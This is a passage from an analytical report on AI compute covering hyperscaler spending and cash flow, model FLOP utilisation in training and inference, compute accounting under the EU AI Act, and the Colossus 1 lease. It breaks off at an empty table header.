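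The same method gave 1.64 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, within 6% of the power-based estimate. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, whereas the spending method requires assumptions about prices and growth during the year.

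Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI shows a larger mismatch between spending and power. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025 but reportedly had about three-quarters as much power capacity at the end of the year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The two figures may also come from different accounting methods.

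Prices from one year or contract may be badly wrong for another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. At the 2024 price of $1.95 an hour, $15 billion would rent nearly 880,000 H100e for a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

### Can the buyers keep paying?

Financial strain is clearest in free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex. In the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon (2026) generated $168.3 billion from its operations, 29% more than in the previous 12 months, but its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because it paid for TPU inventory and a European fine. It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock that quarter.

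Operating cash flow at the five largest spenders was growing by about 23% a year and capex by roughly 70%, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter. If the trends continued for two more years, capex would be 1.9 times cash flow, and nearly half of capex would have to come from savings, lenders or new shareholders.

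The companies can raise a lot of money because they are profitable and most hold large reserves. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases. Nvidia has arranged partnerships with investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*.

Investors will keep lending only if they expect AI to earn enough. If the four largest companies spend 80% of their 2026 capex on AI, that would pay for about 13 GW of server power, or 15 GW of IT power. Under Epoch AI's model, this capacity would cost about $130 billion a year to own and run, including the cost of capital, or almost $200 billion a year if the chips lasted only three years.

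Cloud revenue is growing fast enough to make the lower figure plausible. Amazon's cloud division brings in $184 billion a year, and the company projects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would add over $70 billion in the first year. Microsoft's Azure cloud revenue grew 48% in the latest quarter, and Google Cloud's more than doubled. Not all of this revenue comes from AI, though, and some comes from companies that the cloud providers finance. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036.

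Rental prices are stronger evidence that new chips can pay for themselves. Epoch AI's cost figure of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt comes to about 80 cents per H100e-hour. In October 2026, a B200 rented for $6.01 an hour, or more than $2.60 per H100e-hour. The owner would still have a wide margin after allowing for cheaper long contracts and unrented chips, but that margin could disappear if supply catches up with demand.

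People in the industry disagree about whether money is already the main limit. An article in The Information about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital the "primary bottleneck". These companies rent out AI chips and have no advertising or software business to fund their expansion, so capital may well limit them sooner than it limits Alphabet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading AI developers. Anthropic's revenue growth supports this view. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May.

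Financing looks more likely to become the limit later in the decade. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Once they can no longer gain share, sustaining their recent fourfold annual growth would require total capex to more than double every year, according to Epoch AI. Spending of $1 trillion is already about 3% of US GDP, and two more doublings would bring it to 12% of today's GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to dramatically speed up the whole economy.

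## How much of a chip's peak speed a training run uses

The remaining losses occur after a chip is switched on. For a training run, engineers measure them with model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which they calculate like this:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

Engineers take tokens per second from the training logs and peak speed from the chip's datasheet. They have to calculate the FLOP per token from the model's design, and some of the largest errors arise in this step.

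### Counting the FLOP per token

Training handles each token in two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the software traces the prediction's error back through the model's layers to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that in the backward pass, each layer needs one calculation for the changes to its own parameters and another for the error passed back to the previous layer. Each is about as large as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4N, for a total of about 6N FLOP per token.

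Only the parameters that process a given token count towards N. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of the model's many blocks, called experts. Beam, which the AI company Reflection released in 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token, so training it takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Counting all its parameters would overstate its MFU by a factor of 21.

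The 6N rule also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the rule with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole training run, and the rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% less.

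Attention matters more in small models. The 8-billion-parameter model that Hu trained on texts of 8,192 tokens needs this much arithmetic for each token:

6 × 7.5 × 10⁹ + 1.3 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The last term is attention, at 22% of the total. (The 7.5 billion leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers, because looking up an entry takes no multiplication.)

Hu used GB200 GPUs, which have a dense 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% MFU, each would process:

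0.40 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (5.8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 17,200 tokens per second

Hu measured 18,812 tokens per second in 16-bit training, a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 43.6%. Training at full peak speed would process about 43,000 tokens per second.

### Where the speed goes

Some of the loss occurs because the chip's clock slows under power and heat limits. Pedersen and colleagues recorded the clock speed of an H100 while the chip continuously multiplied large 16-bit matrices. The clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, but the datasheet peak is based on 1,830. At that average speed, the chip could have reached only 74% of its peak even if its matrix units had been busy on every cycle.

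Memory speed also limits the arithmetic units. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it has to do about 295 operations for each byte to stay busy. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, which is at most n/3 operations per byte. Matrices with more than about 900 rows can therefore keep the chip busy in principle. Adding two lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes, which holds the chip below 0.1% of its peak.

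Models do many simple steps between the matrix multiplications. These steps account for very few of the operations but can take up a good part of the time. Programmers reduce this time by fusing several steps into one, so that the numbers stay on the chip in between. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because each expert receives only some of the tokens, which makes its matrices smaller.

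Large runs also lose time to communication between chips. A common arrangement gives each GPU its own copy of the model and a share of the text. After every step, the GPUs have to average the parameter changes they have calculated. Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, a set of formulas for estimating the performance of machine-learning systems, gives the time for this exchange as:

Time = 2 × (n − 1)/n × (data ÷ link speed) + 2 × (n − 1) × delay per message

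where n is the number of GPUs. For Hu's model the data would come to about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Over links of 50 gigabytes per second, and ignoring the message delay, the exchange would take about 0.6 seconds. The 32 GPUs in Hu's test needed about 7 seconds for each step of 4.2 million tokens, so waiting for such an exchange would add 9%. If 320 GPUs shared the same step, the arithmetic would take 0.7 seconds and the exchange would still take 0.6, which would nearly halve the MFU. Giving each GPU more text per step would restore the balance, but beyond some point larger steps improve the model less per token.

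Engineers try to save time by overlapping communication between chips with arithmetic. When training Beam, Reflection found that one routine used so many of each GPU's processor blocks that too few were left for communication. Replacing the routine cut the time per step by 10%. But more overlap doesn't always mean faster training. For *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded detailed timelines of jobs on Nvidia A100s and Google TPUs, and found that steps with more overlap were sometimes slower. The ways of dividing a model that allow more overlap can also require the chips to exchange more data. They also found that one training framework ran up to three times slower than another on identical hardware, even with the best settings they could find for each.

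A simple mistake can lower utilisation nearly as much. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model that ran poorly on 256 H100s because somebody had left a debugging option on, which made the machines exchange extra checking messages every time the GPUs communicated. Turning it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

When a model is too large for one chip, engineers may split its layers into stages and place each stage on different GPUs, like stations on an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of work reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. With p equally long stages and m pieces of work per step, the simplest schedule leaves each GPU idle for this share of the time:

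Idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

If a training run uses eight pipeline stages and splits each batch into 32 pieces, the chips are idle for 7/39 of the time, or 18%. With eight pieces, they are idle for 47% of the time. More complex schedules can reduce this idle time.

Chips also repeat work to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them can take more memory than the GPUs have. The software can discard them and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N FLOP per token, so the chips do 8N FLOP for 6N of useful work. At the same number of operations per second, they process 25% fewer tokens.

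Finally, chips and other parts fail, so jobs that use more of them stop more often. According to Erben and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. At that rate, the 6,144 GPUs that trained Beam would have had about 60 failures in 20 days. The run needed 103 recoveries, though some may have had other causes.

The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step. The job then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, a delay that Reflection calls the "MFU climb". In 19 cases the job crashed again before the climb ended. Failures can slow training less than this. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a failure every three hours lowered MFU by only 1% in the training of Llama 3.

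Measuring each of these losses separately and multiplying them together would probably underestimate the chip's usable speed, because the losses affect one another. For example, a chip that often waits for data draws less power, so it may keep a higher clock speed when it does work.

### Percentages that look like MFU

People quote several other percentages for the same training run, some much higher. The table gives an illustrative value for each, based on a hypothetical run that repeats its whole forward pass.

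| Measure | What it divides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MFU | FLOP the model requires ÷ FLOP at peak speed | 30% |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation | FLOP the model requires plus repeated FLOP ÷ FLOP at peak speed | 40% |
| "GPU utilisation" | Time with any program running on the GPU ÷ total time | 98% |
| Goodput | Time spent on steps that the run keeps ÷ total time | 85% |

Hardware FLOP utilisation counts repeated work, so it is useful for measuring how hard the chips are working but is a poor guide to how fast training proceeds. With full recomputation, it is a third higher than model FLOP utilisation (MFU).

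Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which at least one program is running on the chip. A program waiting for data from another GPU counts the same as one that keeps every matrix unit busy. A run can therefore show 98% GPU utilisation and have an MFU of 10%.

Goodput here resembles Google's runtime goodput, so it doesn't measure how fast the chips work. Multiplying it by the average MFU gives the share of peak speed that went towards producing the finished model, as long as the two figures don't both include the same loss.

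### Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is unusually informative because it gives both MFU and goodput for the same run. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. MFU was 21% when the run was steady, but slow recoveries after restarts lowered the average over all executed steps to 18%.

Goodput was 77% over the whole run. Multiplying that by the 18% MFU gives 14% of peak. Using the steady 21% instead would leave out the climbs, because Reflection counts them in MFU rather than goodput.

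The model's size and the amount of training text allow a rough check. Reflection used 23.8 trillion tokens, so the model required:

6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Reflection uses, the GPUs could have done this much in 21.9 days:

6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 21.9 × 86,400 s ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is 13%, close to the 14% calculated from the reported percentages. An analyst who knew only the number of GPUs and the dates and assumed 40% utilisation would have overestimated Beam's pretraining compute about threefold.

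Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days of the lost time, and excluding those days, goodput would be about 83%. The remaining loss comes to about 47 minutes per recovery, far more than the median restart of 9.7 minutes. A few long outages and the loss of work done since the last checkpoint probably explain most of the difference. Reflection showed that much of this loss was avoidable. After it relaunched the job with better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule, among other changes, goodput rose from 73% to 92% for the last 3.4 days.

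The low MFU is harder to explain from the published details. Beam is a very sparse model. Its chips have to store and update all 501 billion parameters, but MFU counts only the arithmetic for the 23 billion that each token uses. Communication and memory traffic are therefore large compared with the counted arithmetic. Reflection kept the heaviest communication inside racks, where each GPU's link is about 18 times as fast as its link to other racks.

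MFU was even lower in later training on longer texts, at 13.7% with up to 32,000 tokens of context and 7.7% with 512,000. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 21%, because Reflection leaves attention out of its FLOP count, which lowers them more. Attention was only about 2% of the arithmetic in pretraining but takes a much larger share when texts are long.

### Other recent measurements

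xAI, which is now part of SpaceXAI, had an MFU of about 11% in spring 2026, according to a person who described an internal memo to The Information. The company had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. At 11%, they would do as much useful arithmetic as 137,500 similar GPUs at 40%. A researcher at a rival company called the figure appallingly low, but also said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get past 40%.

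The report doesn't make clear whether the 11% describes one training run or all of xAI's chips. It mentions that researchers use many GPUs in bursts and then pause to study the results. If the memo's average included those pauses, the 11% would be closer to fleet utilisation, and comparing it with another company's 40% for a single run would be unfair to xAI.

Pedersen and colleagues looked at 608 training jobs that one of Nvidia's research groups ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The average MFU was 25%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs, and the nine largest averaged only 14%. Size alone doesn't explain the low average, since jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35% and those on 768 averaged 17%, and different groups of jobs trained different models.

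| Run | Chips | MFU | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, dense model with 8 billion parameters | 32 GB200s | 44% | Short speed test in 16 bits |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100s per job | 25% | Average as reported by the training software |
| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | All executed pretraining steps |
| xAI, from The Information | About 500,000 Nvidia GPUs | 11% | Unclear |

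These figures are lower than the usual rules of thumb. Epoch AI's older guide suggests 30% for large language models, and Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60%, citing a 2022 publication. Published figures may also be skewed upwards, because companies with a high MFU may be more likely to report it. For a large mixture-of-experts run on recent chips, 20% seems a safer starting point than 40%, although Beam is only one example and a more experienced company could well do better.

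### Errors in reported MFU

Nvidia's average of about 20% for its internal clusters has a weakness. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their MFU at all, because each team had to add the calculation to its own training software. Pedersen and colleagues therefore developed a measure that needs no knowledge of the model, which they call Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU):

OFU = share of clock cycles with the matrix units active × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock)

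Both inputs come from sensors and counters that Nvidia's data center GPUs already have. OFU should be a little higher than MFU because it counts everything the matrix units do, including repeated and unnecessary work. In controlled tests with single matrix multiplications, it was usually within one to three percentage points.

Comparing OFU with reported MFU exposed some large errors. One job on 288 GPUs appeared to be among the fleet's best, with an MFU of 54%, but its OFU was 26%. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the training software calculated the FLOP as if the experts worked on all 2,048. The correct count gave an MFU of 18%.

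Another group of jobs mixed several kinds of layers, but the software counted every layer as one standard, compute-heavy kind. It reported an MFU of 25%, while OFU was 16%. Together the two mistakes affected 82 of the 608 jobs. When Pedersen and colleagues left those jobs out, the correlation between MFU and OFU rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

A gap between MFU and OFU can also have a harmless cause. A model for generating images and video, running on 256 GB200s, had an MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. The model repeated its forward passes to save memory, and MFU doesn't count that repeated work. Including it gives a measure called hardware FLOP utilisation, which was 33%.

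The peak can be wrong as well as the FLOP count. The H100's matrix units have a maximum clock of 1,830 megahertz for 16-bit work, while the rest of the processor block can run at 1,980. An engineer who calculated the peak from the higher clock would get 1,070 trillion FLOP/s instead of 989 trillion, and an MFU about 8% too low. For Beam, Reflection used the peak of the B300 Max-Q, a lower-power version of the chip. Dividing by the 2,500 trillion FLOP/s of a GPU in a full-power rack would lower Beam's steady MFU from 21% to 19%.

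### Number formats and newer chips

MFU depends heavily on which number format's peak speed it is measured against. With Nvidia's own 4-bit software, Hu's model ran at 64% of the 16-bit peak but at most 16% of the 4-bit peak. Plain 16-bit training had an MFU of 44%, so switching to 4 bits raised MFU measured against the 16-bit peak but cut it by more than half measured against the 4-bit peak. Hu uses the 16-bit peak and notes that the resulting figure could exceed 100%.

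Many runs mix formats. For these, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an average peak based on how long each part would take at full speed. If half the operations use 16 bits, with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and half use 8 bits, with twice that peak, then:

Effective peak = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2.5 + 0.5 ÷ 5) × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The simple average of 3.75 × 10¹⁵ would be too high, because the 16-bit half takes longer. Nvidia accounted for this when calculating the effective peak for a month-long run on 6,144 GB200s that combined 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. Engineers sometimes switched all the arithmetic to 16 bits to look for faults. The GPUs then did about as many operations per second as before, but the MFU rose because the effective peak was lower.

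The ceiling should use the same number format as the peak speed in the denominator of MFU. Multiplying an 8-bit ceiling by an MFU based on the 16-bit peak would double the estimate of usable compute.

MFU can also fall when a company buys newer chips, even if it keeps the same format. Each processor block in a GB200 can do twice as many matrix operations per cycle as one in an H100 but has the same number of ordinary arithmetic units. Overall, the GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast at matrix multiplication but only about 1.2 times as fast at other arithmetic. The speed of its network connection depends on what the owner installs.

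Suppose a training step on an H100 takes 100 milliseconds, of which the matrix arithmetic would need 40 at peak speed. The MFU is 40%. A chip with 2.5 times the peak would need only 16 milliseconds for that arithmetic. The step time then depends on what happens to the other 60 milliseconds:

| Other 60 ms | New step time | Speed-up | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks to 24 ms | 40 ms | 2.5-fold | 40% |
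| Shrinks to 30 ms | 46 ms | 2.2-fold | 35% |
| Stays at 60 ms | 76 ms | 1.3-fold | 21% |

The new chip is faster in every case, even when its MFU is lower. But H100-equivalents assume the full 2.5-fold gain, so a forecaster who applies an MFU measured on H100s to a stock of Blackwell GPUs may overestimate what those GPUs can do. Better software can close some of the gap over time, and Hu's 44% MFU on GB200s shows that a small dense model can already run well on them.

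### The same formula in European law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose". The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

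Developers can estimate their training compute from the model's design, with the 6N rule, or from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters), L the time in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s of each chip and U the average utilisation. This is the MFU formula rearranged. One of the guidelines' examples is a language model with about 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At the dense 16-bit peak, the ceiling for those hours is:

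370,000 × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 1.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The European Commission gives the model's training compute as 6.5 × 10²³, or 49% of that ceiling. The 49% comes from the Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation, not from a measurement. That assumption gives 6.59 × 10²³, and the Commission then seems to have cut off the last digit.

Fifty percent is probably much too high for this model. It has 1 billion parameters, so by the 6N rule it would have needed 108 trillion tokens to reach 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. No other model on the Commission's list used more than 36 trillion. If this model had used that many, its training would have taken about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and utilisation would have been 16%. The GPU-hours may also include other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate.

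The assumed utilisation could decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. In another example, an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100s comes to 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP at 50% utilisation, just above the lower threshold, but 5.4 × 10²² FLOP at 25%, well below it. The guidelines ask for estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer that assumed 50% when its chips had reached 25% would report twice the true figure. Entering the "GPU utilisation" from a monitoring tool as U would produce an even larger error.

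Using the developer's own logs should prevent most such errors, and the design-based method provides a check. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. For chips that run several jobs in different formats at once, they suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the compute but is unlikely to understate it.

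Under the guidelines, developers count all operations equally, whatever their number format, and don't have to count recomputation. *Measuring Training Compute*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends the same. Its argument for leaving out recomputation is that repeating operations saves memory without making the model more capable. It also accepts multiplying chip-days by peak speed as a rough first estimate, without adjusting for utilisation. For Beam's pretraining, that estimate would be nearly eight times the compute the model required.

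## Utilisation across a whole fleet

A training run's MFU describes the chips assigned to that run for as long as it lasts. Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 6% of a year. To estimate what a company's installed chips do in a whole year, an analyst also needs the hours when they have no work and the MFU of everything else they run:

Fleet utilisation = sum over all workloads of (share of fleet × share of hours in use × MFU while in use)

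Analysts should measure the share of the fleet in peak FLOP/s rather than chips, because an idle GB200 lowers the ceiling 2.5 times as much as an idle H100. Racks awaiting installation don't belong in the formula if the analyst has already subtracted them when accounting for the deployment lag.

OpenAI is a useful guide to how a large developer divides its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The fleet in this example has a similar split, while the hours and MFUs are illustrative:

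| Pool | Share of fleet | Hours in use | MFU while in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15% | 90% | 30% | 4.1% |
| Research | 35% | 70% | 20% | 4.9% |
| Inference | 50% | 60% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 68% | – | 12% |

Applying the training run's 30% MFU to the whole fleet would overstate the fleet's output 2.5-fold. Raising that run's MFU to 40% would be a considerable engineering success, but it would lift fleet utilisation only from 12% to 13%. Doubling the inference MFU would lift fleet utilisation to 15%.

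The result also depends on what counts as "in use". A server may have a model loaded but no requests to answer. If the operator counts those hours as in use, the MFU must be an average that includes them. Wongpanich and colleagues found that scheduling goodput at Google is above 95% for jobs of every size, so its chips spend very little time without a job. But they also found that runtime goodput tends to be lower for serving users than for training, probably because user demand fluctuates.

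### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The 10% for inference looks low beside the training figures. The main reason is that a model reads a prompt and writes its answer in very different ways. Engineers call the two stages prefill and decode, and Janapa Reddi gives a simple formula for each:

Time to read a prompt = 2 × parameters × prompt tokens ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved)

Time to write one token = size of the parameters in bytes ÷ memory speed

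A single H100 running a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters needs 1.28 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read a prompt of 8,000 tokens, which takes about 0.26 seconds at half the chip's peak speed. To write one token, the chip has to fetch all 16 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token would take only 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed.

The same gap appears for a model of any size. To reach its peak, an H100 has to do about 295 operations at 16-bit precision for each byte it reads from memory. Each parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so generating text for one user takes only one operation per byte, and the chip reaches at most 1/295 of its peak, or 0.34%. Storing the parameters in 8 bits doubles the generation speed, but the 8-bit peak is also twice as high, so the percentage stays the same. But when the chip processes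 a prompt, it can use each parameter for thousands of tokens after fetching it once, so the limit is how fast it can do arithmetic.

### Serving many users at once

A server can reach a higher percentage of peak throughput by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token. With 60 users, it does 60 operations per byte, which should bring it to 20% of peak.

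The chip achieves less in practice because at every step it must also read the key-value cache, the model's record of each conversation. Users can share this cache only if their texts begin the same way. If each conversation's cache takes up 1 gigabyte, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for about 60 conversations after loading the parameters. Every step then reads 76 gigabytes, which takes 23 milliseconds. The chip writes about 2,600 tokens per second in total, 13 times as many as for a single user, but each user's speed drops from about 200 tokens per second to 44. MFU is 4%, leaving out the arithmetic for attention.

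Companies that run chat services rarely publish their inference MFU. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation*, measured it for three models that process speech and text, each running on one H100:

| Model | Parameters | MFU, one request at a time | MFU, 512 requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagpiper | 8 billion | 0.1% | 10% |
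| OpusLM | 7 billion | 0.3% | 10% |
| OpusLM-Dialogue | 1.7 billion | 0.3% | 3% |

The number of tokens generated per second rose more than a hundredfold. Batching accounts for only part of the increase, because the two columns also used different software. The test kept requests queued so that the chip always had work, but a real service can't count on having enough requests overnight.

Inference MFU also depends on how much the model reads for each token it writes. Suppose each user of the 8-billion-parameter model sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Reading the prompt takes 0.26 seconds of the chip's time, and each user's share of the writing takes 0.38 seconds. Over the whole request, MFU is 23%, more than five times the figure for writing alone. Tasks with long inputs and short answers could therefore have a fairly high MFU. MFU falls again if the server reuses saved results for text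 it has already read, because it skips that arithmetic. My 10% figure for the inference pool could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

Running both stages on one chip causes delays. While the chip spends 0.26 seconds reading a new prompt, each of the 60 other users waits for the time it would normally take to write them 11 tokens. Janapa Reddi cites two systems that address this. Sarathi-Serve cuts prompts into chunks and processes them alongside the writing, which keeps the arithmetic units busy while the chip fetches data. If the two overlapped perfectly, the example request would take 0.38 seconds of chip time instead of 0.64, so the chip could serve 1.7 times as many requests, at an MFU of almost 40%. Real gains would be smaller, because both kinds of work need the same memory and processor blocks.

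DistServe puts the two stages on separate chips. This ends the interruptions and lets the operator match the chip to the stage, though with identical chips the total work stays the same. An H200 reads prompts no faster than an H100, but its memory is larger and faster, so it can hold about 120 of these conversations and read all the data for one step in 28 milliseconds. Moving only the writing to H200s would cut the chip time per request from 0.64 to 0.50 seconds, so the same number of chips could handle nearly 30% more requests. The chips also have to send each conversation's record across the network, which takes 20 milliseconds per gigabyte at 50 gigabytes per second.

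### Why chips stand idle

A service needs enough chips for its busiest hour. If average demand is 60% of the peak and the operator keeps a 20% margin above the peak, on average half of its chips are in use (0.6 ÷ 1.2). Cast AI sells software for managing cloud servers, and its *Kubernetes optimization report* found that GPU use varied widely within the day and differed between weekdays and weekends. Operators can fill the quiet hours with experiments or bulk jobs that have no deadline, if they have any that can run on the same machines.

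Shared research clusters need spare capacity too, because waiting times rise steeply as a cluster fills up. Janapa Reddi gives this formula for the average wait:

Average wait = busy share ÷ (2 × jobs per hour at full speed × (1 − busy share))

If each job takes an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes when the cluster is busy half the time, 4.5 hours at 90% and 9.5 hours at 95%. These figures assume the cluster runs one job at a time. Waits would be shorter on a large cluster that runs many jobs at once, but they also climb sharply near full use.

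Google keeps its chips assigned and shortens the wait for urgent jobs partly by interrupting less urgent ones. According to Wongpanich and colleagues, its scheduler mostly interrupts medium-sized jobs, because very large ones take too long to restart and small ones usually finish soon. Interrupted jobs lose some work, which lowers runtime goodput and offsets part of the time saved in scheduling.

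Research also comes in bursts with pauses in between, as at xAI. Some companies keep GPUs they don't need. Cast AI's president, Laurent Gil, thinks they fear they won't get the capacity back if they release it. Amazon's cloud division gave them some reason to worry in January 2026, when it raised the price of reserving H200s by 15%.

### The Colossus 1 lease

Chips can also stand idle because they don't suit their owner's work. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI had built to train its Grok models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the capacity at more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within the month. Anthropic had been short of compute and capped developers' use, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). With the deal, Anthropic doubled paying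 customers' five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, and stopped lowering them at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers.

Willison (2026) quotes the prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing, which gives a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the final prospectus put that capacity at about 325,000 GPUs. The price works out at about $5.30 per GPU-hour. The companies have since expanded the deal. Anthropic's October prospectus gives a price of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects to happen in December.

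SpaceX's motives are less certain. Its prospectus, quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, presents the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". A Bloomberg report, summarised by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, gave a different reason. SpaceX had wanted to link the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, but ran into network delays, and the mix of chips made matters worse. Bloomberg did not name its sources, and SpaceX did not respond to its request for comment, according to 卜's Chinese account of the report, *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*.

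Analysts at Mirae Asset Securities also blame the mix of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. They estimate that Colossus 1 has roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. GPUs have to finish each training step together, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Tom's Hardware connects this with xAI's 11% MFU, but the mix can explain only a small part of such a low figure. On Mirae's numbers, the site's peak is about 250,000 H100e. If every GB200 slowed to the pace of an H100, the site would perform like 220,000 H100s, a 12% loss.

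Both explanations may be true, since capacity that engineers can't fit into their training plans is likely to go unused. Mixed chips and slow links between sites matter much less for inference, where a small group of GPUs can answer a request without waiting for the rest. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for inference. If it serves its models at an MFU of about 10%, the site may do no more arithmetic per second than it would in a training run at 11%, yet Anthropic considers the capacity worth billions of dollars a year.

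SpaceX now earns more than half its money from renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, and Elon Musk has warned its engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offence. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity it rents "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

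### Are 90% or 95% of GPUs idle?

Several widely repeated claims suggest that nearly all GPUs are idle. Techzine's *95% of GPU capacity goes unused in Kubernetes clusters* takes its figure from Cast AI, which measured average GPU utilisation of 5%. Sherman's opinion piece *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (2026) has the same percentage in its title. Huxiu's *都在说缺算力，90%的AI芯片却被“浪费”了？* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks whether 90% of AI chips are "wasted", relies partly on a remark by Anjney Midha, founder of the AI infrastructure company AMP.

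| Figure | Machines | What it describes | Interest of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
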